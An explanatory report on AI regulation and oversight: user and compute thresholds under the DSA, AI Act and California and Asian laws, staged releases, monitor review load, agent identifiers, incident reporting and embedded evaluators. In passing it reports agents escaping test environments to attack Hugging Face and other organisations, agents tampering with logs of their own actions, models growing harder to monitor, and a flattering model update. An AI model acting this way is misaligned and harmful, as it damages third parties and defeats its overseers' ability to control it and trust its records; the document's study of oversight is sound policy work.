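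Each platform or search engine counts its own users and, at least every six months, has to publish its average number of monthly EU users over the previous six months. The European Commission's *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023) gives non-binding advice on whom to include. Users count even if they have not registered or bought anything. A platform counts anyone who sees its content, while a search engine counts only people who enter a query and see the results. Someone who uses a phone and a laptop should count once, though companies may not track people to find duplicates.

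A service that passes 45 million users takes on the extra duties only after the Commission designates it, and it has four months from then to comply. The Commission can use data besides the company's own figures when deciding whether to designate a service.

ChatGPT is hard to classify under the DSA, which has no category for chatbots. In Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, a Commission source compares ChatGPT to a search engine because it can direct people to websites. The source adds that the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot built into a social network, as Grok is.

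The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, and Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* puts the number of designated services at 28. By January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce the service's risks to minors, mental health, elections and public security, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. It must also pay for independent audits, give approved researchers access to data and publish a register of its advertisements. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in the EU*.

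It is still unclear how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that its 159.1 million EU search users are only some of its users, and that many conversations involve no web search. They argue that OpenAI may have to assess the chat function anyway, as a "related system". If the duties cover only search, they would miss many of the harms that OpenAI has measured, because people who confide in ChatGPT about suicide or a delusion are often not searching for anything.

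### User thresholds in other laws

The EU's AI Act regulates models as well as services. It places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly that their capabilities or reach could cause serious harm across the EU. The Commission can classify a model this way after considering the seven criteria in Annex XIII (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu). Most concern the model itself, such as its size and benchmark results, but two concern its users. One is the number of registered end-users, for which the Act sets no threshold. The other is whether the model has a high impact on the EU market, which the Commission must presume if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU can use it. Reaching that threshold settles only this criterion, so it doesn't automatically lead to a systemic-risk classification.

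California, China and South Korea have chosen lower numbers and lighter duties:

| Rule | Who counts | Threshold | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AI Transparency Act | Visitors or users of a system that generates images, video or audio | Over 1 million a month | Offer a free tool for detecting the system's output, and mark that output as AI-made |
| China's draft rules on human-like AI services | Users of AI companions and similar services | 1 million registered or 100,000 active a month | Carry out a security assessment |
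| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Users in Korea of a foreign company's AI | Average of 1 million a day over three months | Appoint a representative in Korea |

California's legislature passed its law in 2024 and later postponed its start from January to August 2026. The system has to be available in California for the law to apply, but the million users can live anywhere. The law doesn't cover text, so a chatbot that produces only text would be exempt however many people used it.

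China's internet regulator published its draft in December 2025. Several events trigger an assessment, including launching a human-like service and reaching the user threshold, so the threshold works mainly as a second check on services that have grown. Smaller services also have duties under the draft, such as reminding people to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

South Korea's law took effect in January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year before fines. A foreign company must appoint a representative if it has enough users or enough revenue. The duty is modest, but it gives Korean officials someone to contact when a foreign system causes trouble.

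None of these laws counts everyone who uses the same model through different companies' products. Röttger and colleagues propose that every company offering a model, including companies that didn't develop it, should report each month how many people had used it more than a minimum number of times. The regulator would then add up the reports for each model. They expect that companies with a few thousand users would have to report, but that the number of users would count towards systemic risk only when a model had millions.

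The hardest part is counting people who use a model through an API, which lets one company's software send requests to another company's model. The model's owner may see only one customer when that customer runs an app with a million users. Under the proposal, the app's owner would report how many users the app has. Surveys couldn't replace these reports, because most people know they use ChatGPT but not which version of which model answered them.

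The study leaves open whether the AI Act lets the Commission demand such reports. It also acknowledges that the proposal would burden more companies and could distract regulators from models with more dangerous capabilities.

### Compute thresholds

The AI Act can also classify a model as posing systemic risk based on the amount of computation used to train it. Under the AI Act Service Desk's text of *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that number, or of learning that it will, so the duty can begin before training ends. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

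California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Outside estimates of GPT-4's training compute put it above the EU's threshold but below California's. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. South Korea also uses 10²⁶ calculations as a condition for its safety duties.

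A compute threshold is easy to apply early because a developer knows roughly how much computation it has bought before training starts. But a fixed number covers more models every year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected how many notable models would exceed 10²⁶ in three scenarios:

| Scenario | By the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | About 10 | 61 |
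| Median | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 |

The projection combines spending on the largest training run, the computing power each dollar buys, and the number of other models that come close to the largest. In the median scenario, the total roughly doubles each year between 2027 and 2030. The computation used in the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, a threshold set at the size of today's largest run would be only a tenth the size of the largest run 18 months from now.

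The first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10²⁶ was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. The projected 30 is hard to check against the number so far because developers rarely publish their training compute, so any count depends on outside estimates. Epoch AI also counted a model and its later fine-tuned versions as one, while a regulator might count each version, which would change the total. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, but the EU's threshold is ten times lower, so that list wouldn't show how many are above 10²⁶.

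More than 200 models would be a lot for regulators to examine closely. The Commission can raise the EU's threshold to keep up with technical progress, which would keep the list short. But if better methods let a smaller training run produce the same dangerous ability, raising the threshold would exempt models as dangerous as those it was meant to cover.

### Two models under both tests

The two kinds of threshold can give opposite answers. Training compute is roughly 6 × the number of weights × the number of training tokens. Take a small model with 8 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

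6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 7 × 10²³ calculations

Suppose a company runs a chatbot on a model trained with a fourteenth of the computation set by the EU's threshold. The chatbot has 100 million monthly users, 50 million of them in the EU. A rival company trains a frontier model with 3 × 10²⁶ calculations and lets only its own researchers use it.

| Rule | Small model, 100 million users | Frontier model, no outside users |
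|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Covered only if the chatbot works as a search engine or platform | Not covered |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Covered only if the Commission designates it | Above the threshold, but coverage is unsettled |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Covered if it makes images, video or audio | Not covered |
| California's SB 53 | Not covered | Covered, with the main duties if revenue exceeds $500 million |

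The small model could fall outside all four rules if its chatbot only wrote text and never searched the web. It would still have the AI Act's basic duties, such as keeping technical documents, because the European Commission's *General FAQ* sets the usual threshold for a general-purpose model at 10²³ calculations. These duties don't include the assessment of wide-scale harm that the DSA and the systemic-risk rules require.

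A frontier model used only inside the company that developed it is a harder case for the EU. The AI Act applies when a developer makes a model available on the EU market, which includes some internal uses, such as those essential to a product for customers. The Act exempts other internal uses, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says this exemption doesn't apply to systemic-risk models. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations would therefore seem to be covered. But the Act also excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, and a developer could argue that its researchers' use of the model falls under that exclusion.

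SB 53 is clearer because it applies to anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model. Large developers also have to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use.

### Objections to user thresholds

Critics can point to ChatGPT as evidence that user thresholds take effect too late. OpenAI reported 120 million monthly EU users in October 2025, more than two and a half times the threshold. The Commission designated the service ten months later, and OpenAI then had four months to comply. By December 2026, ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide had grown by about half.

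Averaging adds to the delay. If a new service gains 10 million EU users every month, it has 50 million after five months, but its six-month average doesn't reach 45 million until the seventh month, when it has 70 million. Companies have to publish the average only twice a year, so the regulator might not find out for months after that.

Some of this delay is avoidable. The Commission was slow partly because nobody had settled whether a chatbot could be a search engine, so the next designation should be quicker. Monthly reports, as Röttger and colleagues suggest, would also help. A lower threshold could require fast-growing services to prepare their risk assessments early. Even then, a threshold based on past use suits gradual harms such as bias much better than failures that cause harm within hours.

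User thresholds also miss dangerous systems that few people use. The frontier model in the example could help hackers or copy itself to outside servers even with no customers. This is a good reason not to rely on user numbers alone, but compute thresholds miss the small model with 100 million users. Using both covers more cases, though it adds paperwork and requires the regulator to have more kinds of expertise.

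A company could also split its service to stay below the threshold. If it offered one model through five apps with 40 million EU users each, no app would reach 45 million, although the model would have 100 million users even if everyone used two of the apps. The EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law, bans companies from dividing services to avoid its thresholds, and the same rule could work here. Counting each model's users across all apps would also help, but the company could then give each app a slightly different version. The regulator would have to decide how much fine-tuning makes a new model.

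Counting people makes less sense when agents take most of the actions. The DSA lets companies exclude bots they can identify from their user counts. A company with 5,000 business customers, each running 1,000 agents, would serve 5 million agents but have too few users to reach any of the thresholds above, including the AI Act's 10,000 business users.

The AI Act partly addresses this, because Annex XIII also lists a model's autonomy and access to tools. The AI Act Service Desk says these factors can be decisive when the Commission decides whether the model behind an agent poses a systemic risk. A law could instead count the agents running at once, or the actions they take. But lawmakers would need to define "agent" precisely, because otherwise a company could halve its count by merging pairs of agents without changing the work they do.

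Both kinds of threshold also depend on companies' honesty, since developers report their own user numbers and training compute. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from three civil-society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The letter asks the EU to develop ways of checking companies' claims about compute and test results.

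### Whether slow adoption leaves time to adapt

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a reason to worry less about late triggers. They separate progress in AI methods from the slower work of building useful products, and both from diffusion, the adoption of those products by people and organisations. Inventions can come quickly, but hospitals, courts and factories have to change how they work before they can use them widely. When electricity replaced steam, for example, factories took decades to become much more productive, because owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers.

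"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will spread slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous and rules already limit what organisations may do. If this is right, governments will usually see problems while a system is still small enough to correct. The paper favours policies that make society more resilient, such as better cyberdefence and reporting of failures, over strict early limits on who may develop powerful models.

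Narayanan and Kapoor were sceptical of claims that generative AI had spread unusually fast. One survey had found that about 40% of American adults used it, but they pointed out that this use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Opening a chatbot once a week is a much smaller change than reorganising a company around it.

Evidence since then supports parts of the argument. Many firms still struggled to measure what they gained from AI, and experts' median forecast had AI assisting with less than a fifth of American work hours in 2030. But ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years, which does not seem slow, and both near-daily use by Americans and firms' use of agents have been growing quickly.

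The argument still seems sound for hospitals and courts, but much weaker for chatbots and coding agents, which people can start using without anyone having to reorganise. Bias or unhealthy dependence can affect hundreds of millions of people before any institution adapts.

The argument also depends on governments adapting faster than AI spreads, and recent experience isn't encouraging. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not fine the developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. Between those dates, ChatGPT launched and reached a billion users. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the Act's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027 and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products to August 2028. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission their contact point for market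 supervision.

Slow diffusion does not protect against systems that cause harm before release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were part of a test and had no customers.

### How the EU responded when agents left their test environments

The attack on Hugging Face happened shortly before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post. Anthropic also disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

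Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and order developers to reduce risks. It can also fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 11 September a spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases it could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall wouldn't delete model weights that people had already downloaded.

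OpenAI and Anthropic gave the Commission some documents voluntarily, but its AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) describes questions about security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. By late November the Commission had asked for more detail, including the number of incidents, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

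On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Formal investigations could begin that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The main legal obstacle is the Act's exemption for research, because both companies' agents escaped during tests. Some lawyers think this exempts the incidents from the Act. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could instead treat them as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That argument has some merit, since the incidents harmed organisations that had nothing to do with the tests. But the Commission has never argued it in court, and if it fails, the EU could oversee ChatGPT's search function while having little say over experiments in which agents can attack other companies.

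The Commission also has few people for this work. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If Epoch AI's median projection is right, by 2030 there would be about six models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations for each of those 36 staff, not counting the models between the EU's threshold and California's.

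## Monitoring and identifying deployed AI systems

To judge the harm from widely used AI systems, regulators need to know how many are running, what they are doing, for whom, and how often they fail. AI companies hold most of this information and publish little of it:

| Question | Who has the data | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| How many are running? | Companies that run the models | Occasional totals of users, but not of running agents |
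| What are they doing? | The same companies, and businesses that build on their models | Occasional studies of samples |
| For whom? | Mostly the business that offers the app or agent | Very little |
| How often do they fail? | Companies that measure it | Rates for a few kinds of failure |

Even the companies involved have only partial information about a deployed system. When a business sets up an agent on HubSpot's platform, which uses OpenAI's models, HubSpot can't foresee everything the business will do with the agent, and the business can't inspect the model.

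### What developers disclose about their agents

The AI Agent Index, published in February 2026, records what developers make public. Staufer and colleagues used language models to search for candidates, compared the results with other lists and consulted two experts on Chinese AI. Thirty agents met their criteria: 12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for automating business tasks. For each one they filled in 45 fields, on topics such as the developer, the underlying model, the user's control over the agent and its safety testing. They relied on public documents and demos and didn't test the agents. Developers had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four developers sent substantive comments.

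Staufer and colleagues found nothing to enter in 17% of all the fields, but in 56% of the safety fields (135 of 240). Developers were more likely to publish how well an agent performs than how safe it is:

| What the developer documents | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Capability test results | 9 |
| Results of its own safety tests | 5 |
| A safety report on the agent, not just its model | 4 |
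| Safety testing by a third party | 3 |

Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus had it in one. A blank doesn't prove that a developer did no testing, and some developers may have published more since the cutoff at the end of 2025. Even a complete Index would mostly describe products, and it wouldn't show how many copies of each agent are running or how often they go wrong.

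### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can measure failures before most people are exposed to them by releasing a new version gradually. With ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users and the earlier assumption of ten conversations each, a staged release might work like this:

1. The developer gives the new version to a random 1% of users, or 12 million people. Everyone else keeps the old one.
2. It counts failures in both groups for a week. If the old version fails once in a million conversations, an equally good new version will fail about 120 times in the group's 120 million conversations.
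3. It applies a stopping rule that it chose in advance. If failures are independent, the standard deviation is √120, or about 11, so the rule might be to stop if there are more than 153 failures, three standard deviations above the average.
4. If the count stays below the limit, the developer expands the release to 5%, then 25%, then everyone, and repeats the check each time.
5. If the count exceeds the limit, the developer moves users back to the old version, which it must keep ready to run.

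A version that failed twice as often would almost certainly trigger the rule in the first week. One that failed 10% more often would have only about a 3% chance of triggering it, even though a full release would cause 1,200 extra failures a week. The 25% stage would catch that increase about 99% of the time, because random variation is proportionally smaller when the count is larger.

The first stage can easily miss very rare failures altogether:

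| Failure rate per conversation | Expected failures in the 1% stage | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 12,000 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 120 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.2 | 70% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.012 | 1% |

The table assumes that the developer notices every failure. If it notices only one in ten, the 70% figure falls to 11%. A problem that nobody measures also can't trigger a stopping rule. OpenAI first tested its flattering GPT-4o update on a small number of users, and the update passed because those users liked it.

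Staged releases can also miss harms that develop slowly. If people take three months to become unhealthily dependent on a chatbot, a one-week stage will end before any users become dependent. Developers can find the answers that encourage dependence sooner. If a chatbot gives 2.5 billion answers a day, a stage covering 1% of them would produce about 8,000 such answers daily at the rate OpenAI measured for GPT-5.4. A developer could also keep a random 1% of users on the old version for a year and compare the groups, though by then almost everyone else would have used the new version.

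Some failures spread from agent to agent, so they appear only when a system has many users. Suppose that after full release, each affected agent reaches ten others and a fifth of them copy the failure. Then R, the average number of agents each one passes it to, is 2. If the new version first goes to a random 1% of users and only their agents can copy the failure, R is 0.02, and almost every outbreak ends with the first agent. Releasing the version to a few whole companies would be a better test than choosing individual users at random, because the companies' agents would interact with each other much as they would after full release.

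### How many people it takes to review the flags

If an automated monitor flags 0.01% of 12 billion weekly conversations, people have 1.2 million to review each week. A reviewer who spends 2.4 minutes on each conversation can review 1,000 in a 40-hour week, so 1,200 reviewers would be needed. If a careful review takes ten minutes, 5,000 reviewers would be needed.

A large company could afford 1,200 reviewers. At an assumed salary of $50,000, they would cost $60 million a year, or five cents per weekly user. Privacy is a bigger obstacle, because strangers would read over a million conversations a week, including many about health or relationships. If one conversation in a million contained a real failure, reviewers would also get 99 false alarms for each real case, even with a monitor that caught every failure.

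Agents would produce far more to review. If a monitor flagged 0.01% of the 217 billion daily actions that IDC forecasts for 2029, reviewers would face 152 million a week. Reviewing them at the same pace would take 152,000 people. Judging one action also often requires reading the steps that led to it.

### Automated review and private usage analysis

Companies therefore use models to do most of the reviewing. People can then read a small random sample to measure how often the monitor is wrong, which allows a correction:

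true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (share of real cases caught − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a monitor flags 0.17% of users, catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. The true rate is then about 0.08%. But if the false-alarm rate is somewhere between 0.05% and 0.15%, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.13% down to 0.02%.

Errors matter even more when the monitor can block an answer. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes models that screen requests and answers for dangerous information, such as help with weapons. The classifiers cut the success rate of artificial attacks from 86% to 4.4%, but refused an extra 0.38% of real traffic and used about 24% more computing power. At 12 billion conversations a week, 0.38% would be about 46 million extra refusals. A newer version reduced the refusal rate to 0.05%, which would still be 6 million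 a week.

Other tools let analysts study how people use AI without seeing individual conversations. Anthropic's Clio, introduced in 2024, uses a model to summarise each conversation, leaving out identifying details, and then groups similar summaries. It discards groups with too few users and gives analysts descriptions of the rest. On about 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. It works well for learning what people commonly use AI for but poorly for finding rare failures, because the minimum group size that protects privacy can also remove a problem that affected only three people.

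### What an agent identifier contains

Usage analysis can show that agents are causing trouble without revealing who is responsible for a particular agent. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) proposes identifiers for agents, real-time monitoring, and logs of what agents do. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt et al., 2024) suggests giving each instance its own identifier, since two instances of one model can have different users, tools and instructions. The identifier could link to information about the model, the company running it, its safety tests and past incidents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds "identity binding", which links an agent's actions to a person or company that can be held legally responsible.

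The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency, wants to build such a system largely from standards that companies already use for staff and software. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, list several candidates. Together they could work as follows when an employee asks an agent to pay an invoice:

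1. The employer creates an identity for the agent. A standard called SCIM lets it update or cancel that identity across all its systems.
2. When the agent starts, another standard, SPIFFE, gives the running program a cryptographic credential that proves which program it is.
3. The employee delegates limited rights to the agent. OAuth, which many websites use to let one app access another, issues a digital token that represents those rights.
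4. The payment system checks that the token is genuine and covers the payment.
5. The system logs the payment with the identities of both the agent and the employee.

If the payment is fraudulent, investigators can trace it to the employee and the employer. They still have to work out whether the fault lay in the employee's request, the way the employer set up the agent, or the model. Booth and colleagues also leave some questions unanswered, such as how to give an agent only the rights it needs when nobody can predict which steps it will take.

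Progress has been slow compared with the spread of agents. NIST received more than 600 formal responses to the February paper, and on 27 October its staff followed up with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). But two weeks later, in the conference talk *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Galluzzo (2026) still described the demonstration project as planned. The project will start with agents inside businesses and leave out those from untrusted sources, which are harder to identify.

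Few agents identify themselves reliably on the open web. Staufer and colleagues found that 7 of 30 agents publish stable details that websites can use to recognise them, while 6 present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically. A website can check the signature against a public key to confirm that a request came from ChatGPT Agent, but would probably need OpenAI's records to find out which user sent it.

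A registry could link each AI agent's identifier to the party responsible for it, as a vehicle registry does for number plates. If it also recorded when each agent started and stopped, it would give forecasters the count of running agents they lack. A household assistant that made seventeen copies of itself would appear as eighteen linked entries with one owner. Regulators could also cancel the identifiers of every agent that used a faulty model, though this would stop the agents only at services that checked identifiers.

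Such a registry could also expose what millions of people ask their assistants to do. One safeguard is to show websites only a code and release the owner's name only under a court order. Changing the code for every task would protect people further, because websites couldn't combine their records, but it would also make it harder to notice one agent misbehaving on a hundred sites.

### Reporting incidents

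Regulators can learn from incident reports about failures that identifiers and routine monitoring miss. California's SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The public will see only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027.

In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, voluntary US guidance on incidents during training and testing. Its ten practices include securing the monitors themselves, preserving evidence, and strengthening containment before restarting agents. The last three of the ten are to coordinate with those affected, notify the government and share information publicly.

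The guidance covers cases in which an agent takes a significant action that breaks its operator's limits, and neither the operator nor an attacker told it to. The attack on Hugging Face would probably qualify, because OpenAI told its agents to hack something, but not Hugging Face. Harmful advice from a chatbot generally wouldn't qualify, and neither would the actions of an agent that a criminal had hijacked. A reporting system based only on this definition would miss many of the harms that grow with the number of users.

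Incident counts also need usage figures to be comparable. If one company reports 50 incidents in 12 billion conversations and another reports 5 in 100 million, the second company's rate is twelve times as high. But a company that monitors carefully will find more incidents, so ranking companies by reported rates could put careful companies at a disadvantage.

### Assessors inside AI companies

Governments and the public have had to rely on companies' own accounts of their incidents. Outside evaluators traditionally tested a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. The Hugging Face attack, for example, arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees.

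Anthropic announced an arrangement of this kind on 15 October 2026. A team from METR has employee-like access and will publish its results, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their findings. METR had less freedom when it produced its earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers saw only the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have blocked publication, though it removed nothing.

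Even when outside assessors get deeper access, readers may be unable to check their conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR was allowed to disclose the extent of these redactions, so readers know how much they have to take on trust.

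OpenAI's programme, announced on 16 November, is more limited. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

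The terms differ between assessors:

- Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models covertly work against their developers, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains. It can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.
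- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards.
- Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
- Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it accepts no payment and can examine at least one internal-only model, but can't publish results about such models.

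Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The ban on Transluce publishing its findings is a serious limitation, because outsiders know least about internal models. OpenAI's board committee on safety will still receive the full findings.

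These programmes can help with the risks of internal use. They will reveal much less about how often ChatGPT fails its billion users, since OpenAI's first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. An assessor could fill that gap by checking a random sample of the company's monitoring results and publishing the error rate, but not anyone's conversations.

### Evasion and open-weight models

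Monitoring can give companies a reason to hide their agents. If websites block agents that identify themselves, honest developers lose business to developers whose agents imitate people. Amazon threatened Perplexity with legal action because Perplexity's Comet browser agent didn't identify itself. Perplexity argues that an assistant acting for a user works like a human assistant and can ignore a site's instructions to automated visitors. Websites would get more cooperation if they let identified agents do whatever the user could, but some would lose advertising income because agents don't look at ads.

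Agents may also interfere with monitoring. Some agents in the July incident tampered with records of their own actions, so companies should keep logs where agents can't change them. Cryptographic identifiers don't solve this problem, because a stolen credential still looks genuine and an agent with valid permission can misuse it.

Open-weight models leave the largest gap. Someone who downloads a model can run it without sending usage data to the developer or giving its agents identifiers. The gap could grow quickly, because downloadable models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro are much cheaper to run than the best closed ones.

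Chan, Ezell and colleagues suggest that cloud companies and the services AI agents use could help monitor those agents. A cloud company could require customers with thousands of chips to say who is responsible for their agents, and a bank could refuse payments from agents without an identifier. These checks would cover large models on rented hardware and agents that need access to money or accounts, but not a small model running on a laptop or an agent that breaks into a computer through a security flaw.
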